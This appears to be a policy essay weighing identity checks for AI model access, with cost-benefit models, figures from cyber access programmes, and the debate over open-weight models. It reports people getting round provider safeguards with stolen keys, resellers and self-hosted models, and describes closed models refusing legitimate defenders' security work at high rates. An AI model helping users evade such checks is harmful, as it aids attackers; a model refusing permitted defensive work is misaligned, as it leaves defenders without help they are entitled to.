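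A banned scammer profits from returning only if the new account lasts long enough to cover the cost of opening it. Suppose a scammer earns $50 a day and can rent a person's identity for $200. If the company takes ten days to find each new account, the scammer earns $500 per identity and keeps going. If it takes three days, the scammer earns only $150 per identity and loses money. Without an identity check, the scammer needs only a new email address, which is free, so even an account that lasts one day is profitable.

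The check also has to come early enough to identify the offender. Anthropic sometimes asks for ID only after it sees signs of abuse, and an offender who ignores the request loses the account without giving a name.

Companies can warn one another without verified names. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, which is how Anthropic found the Kenyan operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company found a scam network in Cambodia through a lead from WhatsApp. Including a name would keep these warnings useful for longer, because scammers can change their internet address in minutes. But it would also mean telling a competitor that a named person is suspected of a crime, which could be very unfair to someone whose identity a criminal had used.

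### The seller who doesn't ask

A banned person can also look for a company that doesn't check identity. Researchers have tested how easy this is in another market, the sale of shell companies. These companies have no real business and can hide who owns money, so international rules require the firms that set them up to identify the real owner. In a field experiment led by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, researchers posed as consultants from various countries, emailed thousands of these firms and asked what identification they needed. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares two rounds of the experiment, the first with 7,146 approaches and the second with about 5,400.

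| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Required a certified copy of an ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Required an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Required no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the approaches that got a reply led to an offer of a company with no ID required. A customer needed about 11 approaches on average to get such an offer in the first round and 10 in the second. Compliance had not visibly improved after a decade of stricter rules, but the pool of firms had changed between rounds, so the lower number doesn't show that compliance got worse. Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens, where a customer needed more than 25 approaches. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that firms also took little notice of how risky a customer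 looked, and that offering to pay extra made them less likely to follow the rules.

The experiment recorded whether sellers ask for ID but did not measure whether asking reduces crime. EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* says that a missing identity often creates obstacles that police cannot overcome, which is a reason to collect it.

The results are probably weak evidence of how reliably OpenAI or Anthropic would check their own customers. Only a few companies make the leading closed models, and each can apply one automated procedure to everybody. The market for shell companies looks more like the market for resold access and hosted open-weight models, where many small firms sell much the same thing and a customer needs only one that doesn't ask for ID. If governments required all these firms to check IDs, the experiment suggests that they would also have to test whether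 the firms obeyed, which they could do in the same way, by posing as customers.

### Whether careful offenders leave

The main objection to identity records is that careful offenders will avoid creating them by running a downloaded model instead. The company is then left with records of honest users and careless offenders.

Two cases in Anthropic's report give some support to this. A consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance system meant to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's engineering work but not the surveillance. A Chinese military researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences connected it to a self-hosted model. In both cases, the most sensitive work could continue where Anthropic couldn't see it. But both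 people still used Claude for the engineering, which is how Anthropic found out about them.

Defenders of identity checks reply that many offenders are careless. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes members of an influence operation who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they were trying to avoid detection. One user in Anthropic's report volunteered that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The South Korean bank hacker left session histories in open folders.

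These examples show that careless offenders exist, but they weaken the case for checking IDs, because investigators learned about these people without an ID check. A check adds most when an offender leaves no other clue but still hands over a genuine passport, and there may not be many such people.

Defenders also argue that the most dangerous offenders need the strongest models and so can't switch to open-weight ones. Some do want the strongest models badly, but they may keep using them without giving their own names. The Russian-speaking criminal with the fake verification pages tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. This person used stolen keys and would have been very unlikely to show Anthropic a passport.

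An invented example shows how these points combine. Suppose 100 people misuse a closed model and the company introduces an identity check:

- 60 are careless and show their own ID. The company detects 30 of them, and investigators could have named 20 of those anyway, so the check adds 10 names.
- 20 are careful and can manage with an open-weight model. They leave, and the company no longer sees what they do.
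- 20 are careful but need the closed model, so they use borrowed identities or resellers. The company detects 10, and the check helps investigators name 2 who make a mistake.

The check lets investigators identify 12 more of the 80 people who remain, so t, the share of misuse they can trace because of the check, is 0.15. The earlier calculation assumed 0.5. With t at 0.15, attribution would avert 3 units of harm in that calculation instead of 10.

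The value of a verified name as evidence also depends on the offender. A stalker or small-time fraudster often lives within reach of the local police and may not plan far enough ahead to borrow a passport, so a verified account could be strong evidence against them. But these people rarely need the newest model, so a check that covers only the most advanced models or features would miss most of them. To have their names on file, a company would have to check the ID of everyone who uses its ordinary chatbot, which for OpenAI means more than 900 million weekly users.

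## Deciding which access to put behind an identity check

A company that sells a closed model doesn't have to choose between checking everyone and checking nobody. It usually offers the model in several forms, such as an ordinary chatbot, a version with lighter safeguards and a specialised version for a few customers, and it can decide on each separately. The formula for the harm a check prevents suggests an order for the work:

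1. Name the capability and the harm. "Hacking" is too broad to test, but "turning a published Firefox fix into a working attack" is narrow enough.
2. Find the best open-weight model for that task. General rankings can mislead, as Kimi K3's failures at writing exploits showed. If a rival's closed model does the task better and its developer asks for no ID, use that one for the comparison.
3. Measure the difference on the task itself. Test the closed model with the safeguards a customer would face, and the open-weight model without its refusals, because an attacker can remove them.
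4. Ask who would switch and what it would cost them, separately for each kind of attacker.
5. Count what attribution adds, leaving out offenders whom investigators could have named anyway.
6. Set the cost to honest users against the total, including those whom the check refuses by mistake.
7. Fix a date or an event for a review.

Companies may be tempted to skip the last step, because a working check costs little to keep and whoever removes it has to take the blame. Open-weight models trail closed models by about four to seven months on hacking, so a check that depends on that gap needs a review within about four months, or sooner if a new open-weight model exceeds a score the company chose in advance.

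### Ordinary chat and coding

People who misuse an ordinary chatbot mostly do everyday kinds of harm, such as scam emails, harassment and simple malicious programs. Open-weight models are good substitutes for these uses. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that independent measures put Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models. Hosts sell access to large open-weight models cheaply and without checking identity. A reasonable guess is that 90% of the people refused would switch and that they would do 90% as well. Refusal then prevents 11.4 units of harm per 100 attempts, and attribution adds 3 at the lower tracing rate from the previous section.

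Suppose each attempt at misuse would do $1,000 of harm, and verification costs each honest customer $5 in time and lost privacy. The check averts $144 of harm per attempt, so it is worthwhile only if at least one customer in about 30 is trying to misuse the model. Few companies have that high a share of such customers. A company can keep much of the benefit by asking for ID only when it has a particular reason, such as signs of abuse or resale on an account. Traffic that looks like distillation is another good reason, since a developer trying to copy Claude can't get the same result from an open-weight model.

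Coding is harder to classify, because a model that can write a large program can also look for flaws in one. Anthropic deals with this mainly by filtering requests. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models have conservative safeguards that block most cybersecurity work. Programmers can use these models without joining a programme, and only people who want help with the blocked work have to apply.

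### The strongest hacking capabilities

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable hacking model, on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. According to OpenAI's results, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity.

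No open-weight model has a published score on the Linux test. If the best open-weight model can now do what GPT-5.6 Sol could do in the summer, r is about 0.18 (166 divided by 948). A check that stops 60% of attempts would prevent about 50 of a possible 60 units of harm, even if 90% of the people it stopped switched to that model. The estimate is rough, but only a very large error would bring this case close to the chatbot's.

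The number of people worth stopping has probably grown too. In an earlier study by RAND, a research organisation, AI gave participants no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI of April 2026 made such tasks possible for many more people, even without special expertise. A novice who depends on the model for everything loses more than an expert does when they have to use a weaker one.

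Putting this much hacking ability behind an identity check burdens few honest users, since hardly anyone needs it. However, a passport check is weak protection because a criminal can hold a genuine passport. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI also vets its customers, and that it first gave its cybersecurity-focused model to a small number of approved ones because of concern that it could supercharge attacks.

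### Project Glasswing and the shortage of fixes

Anthropic had tried an even narrower release in April. Through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) lists those three companies among them. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people, and predicts that many other companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came close in less than half a year, which shows why it is useful to have events, as well as dates, trigger a review.

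The restriction was meant to give defenders time, so its value depends on how they used that time. Anthropic reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical severity, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

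Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck instead counted fixes, using Anthropic's public records in early November. Poireault (2026) reports his counts in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Valid and unique | 5,276 |
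| Valid, but not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| Reported, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |

In the earlier example of a five-month delay, a check prevented 21% of two years' harm if defenders fixed nothing, and 68% if they fixed a fifth of the remaining weaknesses each month. Fixing 217 of 5,276 flaws in seven months comes to about 0.6% a month, which raises the 21% only to 22%. That rate probably underestimates how quickly defenders fix flaws, because Anthropic added most of the ledger's entries after September and maintainers have had little time to fix them. The ledger also seems to cover mainly open-source software, so it can miss fixes that companies such as Microsoft make to their own products.

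Maintainers complain about the quality of the reports as well as the number. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and that human capacity limited how many it could review. It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything, which leaves the checking to people who are often volunteers instead of to a rich company.

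Garrity also found in September that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Critics can take this to mean that the flaws didn't matter much, but the count is equally consistent with defenders having reached the important ones first. Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Money and staff for patching could therefore increase the restriction's value more than a stricter check would. Some of that patching doesn't need the restricted model. CyberScoop reports that people patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8 at the time.

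### Lighter safeguards for verified defenders

Open-weight models can strengthen the case for identity checks when the customers are defenders, though they are usually an argument against such checks. An attacker with GLM-5.3 has a capable model that seldom refuses, while a security team using an ordinary closed model is often blocked by filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models. The provider can't simply remove the filters, because a request to test whether a flaw is exploitable looks the same whoever sends it. Knowing who the customer is helps the provider tell attackers from defenders.

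An invented example illustrates the value of an identity check. A closed model without its filters succeeds at a security task 60% of the time, and the best open-weight model succeeds 20% of the time. A thousand defenders and 100 attackers want to use the closed model. Each defender's success prevents 1 unit of harm, and each attacker's success causes 10. The identity check stops 80 attackers and deters 100 defenders. Everyone without access to the closed model uses the open-weight model.

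| Policy | Harm prevented by defenders | Harm caused by attackers | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the task for everyone | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Allow it for everyone | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Allow it for verified users | 560 | 280 | +280 |

With these numbers, blocking everyone is no better than blocking nobody, so all the gain comes from telling attackers and defenders apart. The gain shrinks as open-weight models improve, because defenders can use them too. If the open-weight model succeeded 50% of the time, verification would be worth only 70 units. But many defenders have a worse substitute than attackers. A bank may forbid its staff to use Chinese models, and the best American open-weight model is months further behind. If the defenders' substitute succeeds only 10% of the time and the attackers' still succeeds 20% of the time, blocking everyone leaves a balance of −100.

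### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered one level of access to weaker models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
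| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Red Team Access keeps real-time blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review other applicants for that tier.

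Every applicant goes through Anthropic's usual identity verification. Red Team Access also requires evidence that is much harder to borrow than a passport. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and provide a recent client reference, test report or contract. The firm must also run background checks and ensure its testers work on devices it controls.

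Some of the rules deal with stolen access, which an ID check can't prevent. Defense Access now allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will allow no API keys at all. These limits would stop a thief from using a copied key for weeks, as the suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters did. A member who wants to use Claude to protect its own clients needs a separate approval. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let those clients send requests to the model directly, which closes off one obvious way to resell access.

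Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with zero data retention. Anthropic also plans Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control. Both arrangements help companies with confidential code, but if an account with zero retention is misused, investigators will have little more than a name.

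Anthropic tested how much each tier unlocks by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack scenarios, five times each. Without access to the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. An impostor who gets Red Team Access, the middle tier, can therefore use the model's full capability for this kind of work with only monitoring to stop them, which justifies asking applicants for much more than a passport. The scenarios tested attacks, which Defense Access isn't meant to permit, so the 46 blocks don't show that it is useless to defenders.

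### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber early in 2026 and aimed it at more people than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which went to about 40 organisations (Anthropic later put the number at roughly 50). In April, OpenAI expanded its program so that users who passed stronger verification got stronger tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this expansion with Anthropic's release.

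OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels worked in May, using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw and offered harmless alternatives, such as a version scanner. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for specialists, built a program for attacking the live site and tested it on a local copy. This version was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5 but not to be much more capable, so in this case verification mostly affected which requests the model would carry out.

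In August OpenAI reorganised access under the name Daybreak. Members of Daybreak Blue got GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filters, and members of Daybreak Red got a special model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's tests on advanced requests, such as ways to get round a login, the ordinary model responded to 1.5%, the Blue version to 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95%. Removing the filters evidently does little while the model's own refusal training remains. Defenders who pass the check for Blue therefore gain almost nothing for advanced work, and may still find an open-weight model more useful.

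OpenAI has since tried to reach defenders who couldn't afford such tools. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, from September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services.

### Complaints about the gatekeepers

Two companies now decide which security teams get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. About 200 had it or were about to get it, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The October tiers widen access considerably, but independent researchers still can't get Red Team Access, however good their record, so those who test exploits for a living have a strong reason to download GLM-5.3.

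A company can avoid some of these decisions by giving people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Claude Security customers have Mythos 5 scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. An impostor gains far less from this than from direct access, so the company can require less proof of identity. This arrangement doesn't suit professional testers, who need to direct the attack themselves. The list of flaws is also still dangerous if the customer lied about owning the code.

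### Making hosts of open-weight models check identity

All three cases assume today's supply of open-weight models, which governments could change. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment. The usual objection is that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most people get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. MacCarthy adds that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, making them less attractive to ordinary companies and users.

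The same companies could check their customers' identities, which is milder than a ban. This would work best for the largest models, because few people can afford a server that runs Kimi K3 and most who want it need a host. People can share a small model that fits on a gaming card directly with each other, so a rule for hosts would hardly affect it. Hosts that checked ID and kept logs would also give investigators a record of misuse, which today's open-weight users can easily avoid leaving.

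MacCarthy admits that American law can't easily reach offshore hosts, and hopes for cooperation with China on narrow shared interests such as preventing cyberattacks. Until that happens, an attacker needs only one host that doesn't check identity. Requiring hosts to check would also reduce the privacy of honest users, some of whom chose open-weight models so that no company would know what they were doing. Limiting the requirement to models that tests show to have dangerous abilities would spare most of these users.

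### Export controls on hosted access and chips

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right points. The US government has tried applying them to hosted access to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

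A company with verified nationalities on file could have kept serving its American customers. This benefit of an identity check doesn't depend on open-weight models, but it is small if such orders are rare. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". The government's restriction was meant to prevent foreign access to a closed model, but it also gave honest users a reason to stop using closed models altogether.

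Computer chips are easier to control than files. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because its own production is limited. If he is right, stricter export controls would make future Chinese open-weight models lag further behind, and identity checks on closed models would stay useful for longer. Amodei also says that smuggling is rampant, which limits the effect. Just Security is more sceptical, arguing that export controls may cause a delay but can't decide who leads in AI once open-weight releases have spread the technology across every continent. Identity checks would still benefit, because a delay is all they need from the controls.

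### The July 2026 dispute over bans

American officials considered much stronger measures against Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions.

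Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, led an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories, who include Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and CrowdStrike, acknowledge that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few companies can. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Google and OpenAI signed soon afterwards, leaving Anthropic as the only leading AI lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

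Anthropic opposed a ban too, for different reasons. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and proposed chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The letter's signatories also accept legal action against unlawful copying, so they and Amodei disagree mainly over whether wide access favours defenders. Amodei doubts that it does in biology, where an attacker with a capable model might work quickly while a defence takes years.

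Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say closer scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but agrees that restrictions may favour large companies and doubts they would keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

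Testing open-weight models before release would help companies decide which access to put behind an identity check, even if it never stopped a release. If a company knew how well a new model could write exploits before the weights were public, it could review its own checks in time, and defenders would know which flaws to fix first. But in August, the US government's voluntary review of new models apparently left out open-weight ones, which MacCarthy attributes partly to the campaign that Nvidia led.
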